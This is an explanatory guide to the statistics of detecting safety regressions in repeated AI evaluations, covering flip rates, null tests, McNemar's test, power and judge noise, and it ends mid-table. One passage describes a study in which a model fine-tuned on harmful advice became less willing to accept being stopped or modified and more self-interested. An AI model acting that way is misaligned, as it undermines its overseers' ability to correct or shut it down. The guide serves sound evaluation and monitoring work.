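# Confirming safety regressions in repeated AI evaluations

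## What a regression flag says and the two ways it can be wrong

Repeated evaluation means giving an AI system the same tests more than once and comparing the results. A developer may run a fixed set of tests on successive versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, compares GPT-5.5's scores with those of three predecessors in nine categories of disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that testers had found in earlier periods. An evaluator may instead test one deployed system at intervals. The reason, according to Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is that providers update models under unchanged names and businesses fine-tune them for special tasks, so a model that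 passed its safety tests on release may behave differently a month later.

A regression is a real worsening relative to a baseline, which is the earlier version or the earlier set of results. A lower score is fairly weak evidence of a regression until it is known how much scores vary when nothing has changed. GPT-5.5 scored below its immediate predecessor in six of the nine categories, but OpenAI judged most of the drops not statistically significant, meaning that noise could have produced them.

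The noise comes largely from the models themselves. They usually choose words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran the same command twice on an unchanged Llama model, over some 25,000 test items. The overall score moved by only 0.02 percentage points, but 1.3% of the items flipped, meaning they changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Flips can be far more common. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on the first run and 8 on the second. The totals were similar, but 7 of the 18 verdicts had changed, four in one direction and three in the other.

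### The running example

In a hypothetical example used from here on, a safety suite has 1,000 prompts, each of which a system either passes or fails. The baseline and the current version both answer every prompt, and their scores differ on 100 of them (10%).

If the current version is as good as the baseline, those 100 flips should divide about evenly between prompts it newly fails and prompts it newly passes, though chance will usually make the split somewhat uneven. The standard error measures how far the measured difference typically falls from the true one because of chance. Each flip counts as +1 or −1 and every other prompt as 0, so when the versions are equally good, the variance of the difference is the flip rate divided by the number of prompts, as Kübler and colleagues show. Here that gives a standard error of √(0.10/1,000) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If two versions are equally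 good, about two-thirds of comparisons between them will show a difference within 1 point of zero, and about 95% will show one within 2 points.

The evaluator wants to catch a real regression of 2 points.

| Expected result on 1,000 prompts | No regression | Regression of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on baseline, fail on current version | 50 | 60 |
| Fail on baseline, pass on current version | 50 | 40 |
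| Same score on both | 900 | 900 |
| Drop in pass rate | 0 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the drop | 1 point | 1 point |

The whole signal is ten prompts that moved from the second row of the table to the first. Unless stated otherwise, any follow-up test runs 1,000 new, comparable prompts on both versions, so it has the same standard error.

The 10% flip rate is a reasonable assumption. Kübler and colleagues give about 10% as typical when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, though in one of their own comparisons a heavily pruned model flipped 21% of items. Two versions with substantially different training could well flip more than 10%. At 20%, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and a 2-point regression would be harder to detect.

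Because both versions answer the same prompts, most of the error in their pass rates cancels when the two are compared. An evaluator who treats the pass rates as independent misses this and overestimates the error in the difference. With pass rates near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, that mistake inflates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, so the evaluator dismisses real regressions as noise.

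### False alarms and missed regressions

Suppose the evaluator flags any version that scores at least 2 points below the baseline. The evaluator can then raise a false alarm (a type I error) by flagging a version that has not become worse, or miss a regression (a type II error) by not flagging a version that has.

The false alarm rate is the probability of a flag when nothing has worsened. It is about 2.3% when the threshold is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point. Power is the probability of a flag when there is a real regression of a stated size, and one minus power is the probability of missing that regression. For a true regression of 2 points, this rule has a power of only 50%, because the measured drop is equally likely to land above or below the threshold. For a true regression of 4 points, the same rule has a power of about 98%, so a power figure can only be interpreted if the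 size is stated.

Lowering the threshold to 1 point raises the power against a 2-point regression to 84%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 16%, or roughly one unchanged system in six. The same tradeoff applies to monitors that check a model's output as it is produced. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that false alarms became frequent when the alarm was set to miss few unsafe outputs. The paper also identified no existing monitor for language models that guaranteed a limit on misses; the guarantees it found covered only false alarms. An evaluator who reports a false alarm rate without the power leaves out how often the rule misses real regressions.

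More data can reduce both false alarms and missed regressions. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error halves to 0.5 points, and a threshold of 1 point gives a false alarm rate of 2.3% and a power of 98%.

These figures all assume a one-sided test, which flags only drops. A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, so part of its allowed false alarm rate covers improvements. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they want to know whether a model has become worse, and this makes their test more sensitive to drops. They also use the customary 5% false alarm rate, though they note that the number has no deeper meaning. In the running example, a one-sided 5% test has a threshold of about 1.6 points and catches a 2-point regression 64% of the time.

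The chance that a flag is right depends on how common real regressions are, so a false alarm rate of 2.3% does not mean that 97.7% of flags are right. Imagine 1,000 comparisons under the 2-point threshold, in which 100 of the new versions are 2 points worse and the other 900 are unchanged. The rule flags about 50 of the worse versions and about 20 of the unchanged ones, so roughly three flags in ten are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 versions are worse, the rule flags 5 of those and about 23 unchanged ones, so more than eight flags in ten are false. The possibility that many flags are false is the main statistical argument for a follow-up test.

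Power applies only to regressions that the suite can register, and some would go undetected however many prompts it held. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude models in August and September of that year. The first initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, almost four weeks later. Anthropic blamed its late detection partly on noisy evaluations, and larger samples can reduce that noise. It also found that its evaluations did not capture what users were complaining about, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A larger sample of the same tests would probably have helped much less with that problem. Kaplan deliberately produced a starker case by fine-tuning a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it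 harmful, and comparing it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest was about 1 point lower than the copy's, well within noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points.

### From preliminary flag to outcome

The first result that crosses the threshold is a preliminary flag. In the running example, the baseline might pass 900 prompts and the current version 880, a drop of 2 percentage points. The evaluator then runs a follow-up test or, under some rules, waits for the next scheduled test. The flag ends in one of three states.

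A flag is confirmed if the follow-up reproduces the drop under a rule the evaluator set in advance. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the second result can usually find one that the result meets. A flag is unconfirmed if the evaluator ran the follow-up properly and the drop did not reappear. It is unresolved if the follow-up is missing, invalid or too small to be decisive. For instance, a follow-up of 100 prompts would have a standard error of 3.2 points and could hardly distinguish a 2-point regression from no regression.

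Tests can go missing for mundane reasons. In the experiments for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), one tool had updated itself by the night its formal runs were due to start. The version check blocked it, so none of those runs took place. If one of them had been a follow-up test for a regression flag, the flag would have been unresolved. Recording it as unconfirmed would have treated missing evidence as a reassuring result.

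A flagged regression can be real even if a proper follow-up fails to confirm it. A real 2-point regression that has crossed a 2-point threshold once has only an even chance of crossing it again on fresh prompts, so a follow-up that applies the same threshold will leave half of such regressions unconfirmed.

Kaplan's study contains flags of both kinds, on a model he had deliberately trained on harmful advice. A small preliminary run across seven dimensions of behaviour showed a drop of about 18 points on self-interest and a borderline drop of about 16 points on willingness to accept human oversight. He then wrote new questions for both. Self-interest fell again, by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. He had expected a somewhat smaller drop, because a measure selected for its large drop has often been lowered by chance as well as by a real decline. Acceptance of oversight fell much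 less this time, and the drop was not robust, so he treated it as suggestive only. In the terms used here, only the self-interest flag was confirmed. But when he switched the model's reasoning off, acceptance of oversight fell by 17 points, so the unconfirmed flag reflected a real decline that the follow-up could barely detect with reasoning on.

### Three things "real" can mean

People who ask whether a drop is real may be asking any of three questions.

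One question is whether the drop is larger than chance would plausibly produce between two equally good versions. A follow-up test addresses this directly. If the versions are equally good, a second drop of 2 points or more on fresh prompts again has a 2.3% chance of occurring, and two in a row would happen about once in 2,000 tries.

Another question is whether the drop persists on other prompts and on other days. A repeat test can help answer this too, though it may miss faults that come and go. One of the bugs in Anthropic's postmortem behaved differently depending on what ran before or after it, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. After a long investigation, the engineers could not reproduce that bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change there as a precaution.

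A repeat test only partly answers whether the system caused the drop. If the drop comes back, accidental differences between the two tests, such as an odd batch of prompts or a server fault on one afternoon, become a less likely explanation. But anything that stayed the same in both tests could still have caused it. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 in the hate category, against its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and traced the score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which its policies permit. More prompts of the same sort, with the same scoring, would most likely have shown the drop again, and the evaluator would have confirmed a regression when safety had not declined. Hardware can also produce a repeatable gap. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, more than the whole regression in the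 running example. If someone tests the baseline on one instance and the current version on another, the difference between instances may produce the same gap in every repeat.

When the test material comes from live use, a regression flag may reflect a change in the users rather than in the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an unchanged question-answering model received harder questions from the 200th time step. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the paper's monitor raised the alarm at around step 500. The harder questions had caused a lasting drop in performance, well beyond noise. Running the same fixed test suite on both versions of a model avoids this problem.

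The third question also depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction to keep answers short that the company had added to its coding tool's system prompt. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected. The instruction had therefore caused a regression in the coding tool but not in the underlying models, which had not changed.

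## Measuring how much scores vary when the system has not changed

The running example assumed that the two versions score differently on 10% of prompts, which makes the standard error 1 point. With a real test suite, the evaluator has to measure the noise before setting any threshold. A 2-point threshold has a false alarm rate of 2.3% if the standard error is 1 point, but 16% if it is 2 points.

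### Where the noise comes from

Scores on an unchanged system depend on the sample of prompts, random variation in the model's answers, the AI judge that scores them, and the serving software and hardware. To estimate the noise from one source, the evaluator repeats that part of the test and keeps the rest fixed.

| Source of noise | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | The calculation, on random resamples of the scored prompts | Answers and scores |
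| Variation in answers | The model's answer to every prompt | Prompts, judge, server |
| AI judge | The scoring of stored answers | Prompts and answers |
| Serving software and hardware | The whole run, on another server or day | Prompts, model settings, judge |

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the effect of which prompts are drawn data noise, and the effect of a model's answers varying on the same prompt prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total variance. Rerunning the same prompts reveals only prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, its score on a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

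Some data noise remains even when both versions answer the same prompts. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that data noise was usually smaller than prediction noise. On one set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. All of these tests measured correctness, so the relative sizes may differ in safety tests.

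In the running example, suppose the evaluator runs the baseline twice and 8% of prompts flip. Then about 8 percentage points of the 10% flip rate between versions come from varying answers, and 2 come from prompts on which the versions really differ. Averaging four answers per prompt on both versions cuts the 8 points to 2, which reduces the total to 4 and the standard error to 0.63 points. Spreading the same number of answers over 4,000 different prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. Adding new prompts is therefore better than repeating existing ones, if the evaluator can write enough of them.

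An AI judge may score the same answer differently when asked twice. Kaplan (2026) measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, the study from which he adapted his method for detecting drift. He had a judge rate a fifth of the answers a second time on a seven-point scale. The two ratings were identical 86% of the time and never differed by more than a point. This inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance in a comparison.

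Changing the judge affects scores far more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges scored 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Kaplan's figure is much lower because he kept one judge throughout. When he had a second judge rate some of the same answers, its ratings differed from the first judge's by a constant 0.36 points, more than the 0.3 points he had chosen as the smallest difference of practical interest. An evaluator who switches judges between the baseline and the current version could therefore report a regression of that size in an unchanged system.

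### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer. Commercial services still return different answers, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

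The cause is rounding errors that vary with hardware, software and server load. A computer rounds each intermediate result, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the order of the additions is not fixed. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. The Thinking Machines post, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, attributes the variation mainly to server load, because the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

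Changing how an unchanged model is served can affect its results enough to matter. Kübler and colleagues served their Llama model with different software, on one processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. Each change flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of items, about twice as many as a plain rerun. None of the changes made the model significantly worse overall, but on one small benchmark a change of hardware alone moved the score by 0.53 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the numerical variation. But providers usually serve models at 16 bits or fewer, so a test at 32 bits would not reproduce what users get.

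Temperature zero can also hide uncertainty without reducing the total noise. On a coding benchmark, Sida Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. For refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the average flip rate across random seeds was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single answer at temperature 1 matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. It makes sense to test at the temperature users will get and measure the noise there.

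### The null test, step by step

A null test compares two runs of an unchanged system. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, because the two runs are interchangeable. Any measured difference is therefore noise or a fault in the test.

1. Take the baseline system and fix the prompts, the temperature, the judge and its instructions, and the limit on answer length.
2. Run the whole suite twice. If the real comparison will involve different servers or days, use different servers or days here too.
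3. Match the two scores for each prompt and count the flips in each direction.
4. Subtract one count from the other and divide by the number of prompts. The result is the measured difference.
5. Divide the flip rate by the number of prompts and take the square root. The result is the standard error.
6. Check whether the difference is within two standard errors of zero. About one null test in twenty will fall outside by chance, so repeated failures point to a fault or to noise that step 5 leaves out.

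In the running example, the baseline's second run might fail 43 prompts that the first run passed and pass 37 that the first run failed. The measured drop would then be 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. McNemar's test, a standard way of setting the threshold, uses the same two counts.

Some evaluators skip the matching, run the suite a few times and measure the spread of the overall scores, which wastes data. In Sida Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, each with an even chance of a pass, the variance of the noise estimate was about 500 times larger when it came from the five overall scores than when it came from the individual questions. Estimating noise from individual questions works only if the noise affects each question independently, as it does when a model samples its answers, but a slow server or a different training run can shift many answers together.

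Kaplan's earlier study added a null test for software, using speculative decoding. In this method, a small model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. Any clear drop in quality must then come from a fault in the code or the test, and the check exposed two such faults during development. When a new model version arrives with new serving software, an evaluator can do something similar by first running the old model on the new software.

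Running the baseline twice also makes later comparisons more reliable. If the evaluator reuses a single baseline run that happened to score high, every later version will look worse than it is. In a pilot with one baseline answer per prompt, Kaplan found that about half of the variance in each version's score was common to all versions. Averaging two baseline answers reduced that share to 12%.

### Kaplan's calibration on two open models

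Kaplan's drift study applied the null test to safety behaviour. He used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, or whether the model declines resources or powers that its task does not need. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question in both sets was worded six ways, giving 180 prompts per set. A third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Every version of each model answered every prompt twice, and a separate model classified the answers.

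Kaplan compared the two runs for 40 combinations of model version and settings. Self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, but the average difference was only 0.6 points, presumably because rises and falls cancelled out. The 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, exactly the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 case for oversight and in none for harmful requests. The test was therefore sound, but it was coarse because an unchanged model's score typically moved by more than the 2-point regression in the running example.

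He then estimated how much each source contributed to the variability. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%, and the remainder, up to 25%, reflected real differences between versions that varied from question to question. As long as the same classifier is used throughout, adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier would.

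Kaplan defines the smallest detectable shift as the change that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The table gives this shift in percentage points for one representative comparison in each setting.

| Setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
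| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Much of the contrast on self-interest comes from the starting scores. Qwen gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with it off, while Llama did so about 63% of the time. Pass-or-fail scores vary least near 0% or 100%, but a change can also go unseen when the score is near 100%, as happened with Qwen until Kaplan switched its reasoning off. The set of harmful requests was too small to reveal anything but a large shift.

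The same formula gives a smallest detectable shift of 2.8 points for the running example. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,000 prompts, and reducing it to 1.4 points would take about 4,000.

These results come from a single-author preprint on two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan calculated the detectable shifts after the experiments. The procedure probably also works on larger systems, but an evaluator should not reuse the numbers.

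### Why related questions count as one

Six paraphrases of a question give less information than six different questions, because a model that gets one paraphrase wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Kaplan therefore treats each question as the independent unit. To calculate an interval, he draws 30 questions at random from the 30 he has, allowing repeats, and keeps all the paraphrases of each. He recalculates the difference, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

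Ignoring the similarity between paraphrases can be a serious mistake. In Kaplan's data, that similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. He also points to an eight-question evaluation by Betley and colleagues, where even thousands of replies would come from only eight independent questions.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the running example were 200 questions with five paraphrases each, and the similarity between paraphrases tripled the variance of the score. The standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 1, and the 2-point threshold would have a false alarm rate of 12% instead of 2.3%. The same problem arises with prompts built from one template or many test items about one document.

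### Why noise within one run is not enough

An evaluator can measure the noise within a run very precisely and still underestimate how much runs differ from each other. For example, in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, and monitored five statistics of its internal representations. After 300 steps, Wang split each training run into a healthy branch, which continued normally, and several branches with a changed training recipe.

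The monitors added up deviations from the normal level over successive checks. Wang set the normal level, the spread and the alarm threshold from the healthy branches of two runs, then tested the monitors on the healthy branch of the third, repeating this until each run had been the test case once. The monitors raised a false alarm in all three cases, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations.

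The standard deviations measured variation within a run, but the runs also differed from each other. One statistic was 814.2 in one run and 812.9 and 813.1 in the others, while its standard deviation within a run was 0.5. The monitor added this constant gap to its total at every check and raised a false alarm at the sixth. Measuring each branch from its own starting point removed one of the three false alarms, but the other two branches still set off the monitors. A simpler monitor, based on the model's error in predicting unseen text, raised no false alarms.

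This was a single-author workshop paper on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the monitors did not measure safety scores, so the size of the effect may well be different elsewhere. But Kaplan found something similar when he read his models' internal states. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by 1% to 3%, while retraining with another seed changed some of them by about 20%. His behavioural scores were more stable across seeds and agreed within their intervals.

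For a deployed model, differences between runs are more likely to come from servers than from training seeds. Suppose these differences add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point in the running example. The total standard error is then √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points, and the 2-point threshold has a false alarm rate of about 8%. Adding prompts does not reduce the noise between runs, so with 4,000 prompts and a 1-point threshold, the false alarm rate would be 19%, not the 2.3% calculated earlier.

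Messing finds the same weakness in common evaluation pipelines. In his safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was roughly two to three times the reported figure. (Kaplan cites the range as 40% to 60%, possibly from an earlier version.) The usual calculation omits variation from which judge is used and how its instructions are worded. In a simulation based on AI judges' scores for pairs of chatbot answers, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over all three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Coverage was lower than with 100 comparisons because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result from one judge and one wording.

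A regression test probably needs only part of this correction. If one judge scores both versions, its general strictness cancels out. Messing acknowledges that his intervals are too wide when the evaluator does not want to generalise beyond a fixed set of judges. But a judge may be stricter with one version's style of refusal than with the other's, and his model does not account for that. Messing declares in the paper that MLCommons, which releases AILuminate, paid his salary.

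He advises treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty, and this advice applies to regression tests. He notes that OpenAI calculates intervals in its system cards by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns these may be too narrow.

### How many null runs are enough

One pair of full-sized runs is enough to measure prediction noise, because every prompt contributes to the estimate. If 80 of 1,000 independent prompts flip, the true flip rate is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%, which puts the standard error between 0.8 and 1.0 points.

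Variation between runs is harder to estimate because each run gives only one overall score. If those scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be almost three times the estimate from 5 runs, 1.8 times the estimate from 10, and 1.5 times the estimate from 20. About 10 runs, spread over the servers and days that real comparisons will involve, seem a reasonable minimum. An evaluator can collect these runs over time by rerunning the baseline at every scheduled test, much as Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session.

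Checking the false alarm rate by counting false alarms takes many more null tests. After 10 null tests with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. An evaluator would need 59 such tests without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and about 130 to show that it is below 2.3%. Even Kaplan's 2 false alarms in 40 tests are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%. With only two healthy runs for calibration, Zhaohui Wang could not verify his target of 0.5% per monitor. Most evaluators will have to calculate the false alarm rate from an estimated standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution.

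A clean null test does not show that the suite can detect a regression, because a judge that passed every answer would also produce a difference of zero every time. The evaluator also needs to test a version that is known to be worse. In his earlier study, Kaplan included two such versions, which previous measurements had predicted would score 0.59 and 1.05 points lower on the seven-point scale. The test detected both drops, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. A suite's sensitivity to one known regression is therefore only a rough guide to its sensitivity to others.

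When an evaluator tests a model through an API, they cannot be certain that the model stayed the same between the two runs, because the provider may have updated it. Running them back to back reduces that risk but leaves out the day-to-day variation that the null test should measure.

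## Setting the threshold for a preliminary flag

An evaluator who has measured the noise can decide how large a drop should raise a preliminary flag. Kübler and colleagues propose a test that uses only the number of prompts the current version newly fails and the number it newly passes.

### Counting flips in each direction

If both versions pass a prompt, or both fail it, that prompt has no effect on the difference between their pass rates. The current version is worse exactly when a flip is more likely to go from pass to fail than the other way. If nothing has changed, each flip is a coin toss, which leads to an exact test:

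1. Count the flips from pass to fail (b) and the flips from fail to pass (c).
2. Calculate the probability that b + c fair coins would land heads at least b times. This probability is the p-value.
3. Raise a preliminary flag if the p-value is below the false alarm rate chosen in advance, such as 5%.

This is a one-sided form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. In the running example, the current version newly fails 60 prompts and newly passes 40. A hundred fair coin flips give 60 or more heads 2.8% of the time, so a 5% test raises a flag. It would also raise one at 59 new failures out of 100 changed results (4.4%), but not at 58 (6.7%). For 60 new failures, an exact two-sided test would double the p-value to 5.7% and raise no flag.

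When there are many flips, the normal distribution is a good approximation. The evaluator divides the drop by its standard error and raises a flag if the result exceeds 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. With a standard error of 1 point, the threshold is a drop of 1.645 points. For a 2-point threshold, the approximation gives a false alarm rate of 2.3%, slightly below the exact rate of 2.8% with 100 flips.

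Treating the two pass rates as independent would sharply reduce this test's power. With pass rates near 50%, the evaluator would use a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per prompt instead of the flip rate, 0.1. This causes the 2.2-fold error mentioned earlier. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold would rise from 1.6 points to 3.7, and the power against a 2-point regression would fall from 64% to about 5%. The test would lose less power at the running example's pass rates of about 90%, where the threshold would be 2.3 points and the power 38%.

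### How power depends on prompts, threshold and flip rate

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of the test:

power = 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/p))

Here δ is the true drop, N is the number of prompts, and p is the flip rate. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and t is the threshold in standard errors, which is 1.645 for a 5% test. The term δ√(N/p) is the true drop divided by its standard error. In the running example it equals 0.02 × √(1,000/0.10) = 2, so the power is 1 − Φ(−0.355), or 64%.

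The next table applies the formula to suites of different sizes, with a 10% flip rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Threshold (points) | Power against a 1-point regression | Power against a 2-point regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 13% | 26% |
| 500 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 17% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 41% | 88% |
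| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 64% | 99% |

Detecting a regression half as large takes four times as many prompts. It takes 1,546 prompts to detect a 2-point regression with 80% power, and 2,141 with 90% power.

An evaluator who cannot add prompts can only adjust the threshold. With the suite fixed at 1,000 prompts, the table below shows how many false alarms to expect from a year of weekly tests on a system that never changes.

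| False alarm rate | Threshold (points) | Power against 2 points | Power against 4 points | False alarms in 52 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 76% | Over 99% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 64% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 37% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 14% | 82% | 0.05 |

An evaluator who can run a follow-up test every couple of months could accept a 10% false alarm rate and catch three-quarters of 2-point regressions at the first test. A threshold of 0.1% makes sense only if regressions smaller than about 4 points do not matter much.

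The flip rate affects power as strongly as the number of prompts does. With 1,000 prompts, the power to detect a 2-point regression is 88% if 5% of prompts flip, but 41% if 20% do. Kübler and colleagues therefore point out that the number of items needed to detect a drop of 0.2 points with 95% probability depends on the flip rate. Their formula gives about 270,000 items at a flip rate of 10% and 54,000 at 2%.

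The paper recommends leaving out prompts that are unlikely to flip, because unflipped prompts carry no information about the difference. In its test, an unchanged Llama model answered 12,032 questions from a knowledge benchmark ten times, with some randomness. Its score never varied on 5,604 of them. The other 6,428 questions accounted for 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by one compression method and 2,116 of the 2,472 caused by a harsher one.

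This could save a lot of money, but it seems risky for a safety suite. The prompts that a baseline refuses every time may be the ones where a new failure matters most, and small random variation in the baseline poorly predicts what a retrained version will get wrong. Even in this experiment, 14% of the harsher method's flips were among the omitted questions, compared with 11% for the milder one.

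### What the test detected in real models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on 17 variants of four models. Four of the variants were theoretically lossless (the plain rerun and the three changes of serving setup described earlier), and the test flagged none of them. This is only weak evidence about the false alarm rate, since a test with a 5% rate would flag none of the four 81% of the time. The paper's simulations are more convincing, because they ran 1,000 comparisons per setting and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, apart from sampling error.

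The other 13 variants used compression that can reduce quality. The table shows four of them, with p-values from the test described above.

| Variant | Newly failed | Newly passed | Drop (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, weights at 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | Below 0.0001 |
| Llama 8B, attention data at 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, attention data at 8 bits | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
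| Llama 8B, weights at 8 bits | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The paper's claim that its tests can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation is based on the 0.29-point drop. "Confidently" seems too strong, because the drop is about two standard errors, the same strength of evidence as the 60–40 split in the running example. Even if none of the 13 variants had become worse, a 5% test would flag at least one of them about half the time. One reason to believe the result is that the same change clearly harmed the smaller Llama model. Without that evidence, the drop would be a typical preliminary flag that needs a follow-up test.

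The paper also uses two other tests, which combine results from several benchmarks in different ways, and counts a variant as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. These two tests both give p-values of about 0.013 for the last variant in the table, so the rule flags that variant for a drop of 0.11 points.

Simpler rules do worse. A fixed 2-point threshold would miss the first two drops in the table, although both are well beyond noise. Flagging any variant with at least 5% flips would catch them, but it would also flag a Llama variant whose score rose by 0.04 points while 8.7% of its items flipped. The flip rate doesn't distinguish answers that got worse from answers that improved.

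### Several answers per prompt and graded scores

An evaluator who collects several answers per prompt must not count them as separate prompts. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt and the evaluator runs the suite four times. The 60–40 split becomes 240–160, and the p-value falls from 2.8% to about 0.004%, even though the evaluator has learned nothing.

Kübler and colleagues instead average the scores for each prompt and use a permutation test, which also works for graded scores such as a judge's rating from 1 to 7. The evaluator first calculates the drop on each prompt. A computer then reverses the sign of each drop at random, as if someone had swapped the labels of the two versions on that prompt, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of random averages at least as large as the real one. (The paper adds one to both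 counts so that the p-value is never zero.)

Turning graded scores into passes and fails discards information. On a question-answering benchmark that scores answers by their overlap with correct ones, a Llama model's average score fell from 59.2% to 58.2% after compression. The permutation test on the graded scores gave a p-value of 0.0014. When the researchers counted every answer scoring above 50% as a pass, the p-value was 0.047.

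### The margin and three possible verdicts

A drop often falls short of the threshold only because the suite is small. With 250 prompts, a real 2-point regression goes unflagged 74% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) summarises the problem as "Detection is not certification", meaning that failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none.

To conclude that a system has not regressed, the evaluator needs a margin, the smallest worsening that is large enough to matter. In the running example it is 2 points, or 20 more failures per 1,000 prompts. The evaluator then calculates a 90% interval for the drop by adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. There are three possible verdicts:

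- **Regression:** the whole interval is above zero. The evaluator raises a preliminary flag.
- **No regression:** the whole interval is below the margin. The evaluator can rule out a worsening that matters.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes both zero and the margin.

With 1,000 prompts, a measured drop above 1.645 points triggers a flag, and one below 0.355 points rules out a 2-point regression. A drop between the two is inconclusive. The table shows how often each verdict occurs.

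| True drop | Regression | No regression | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 64% | 31% |
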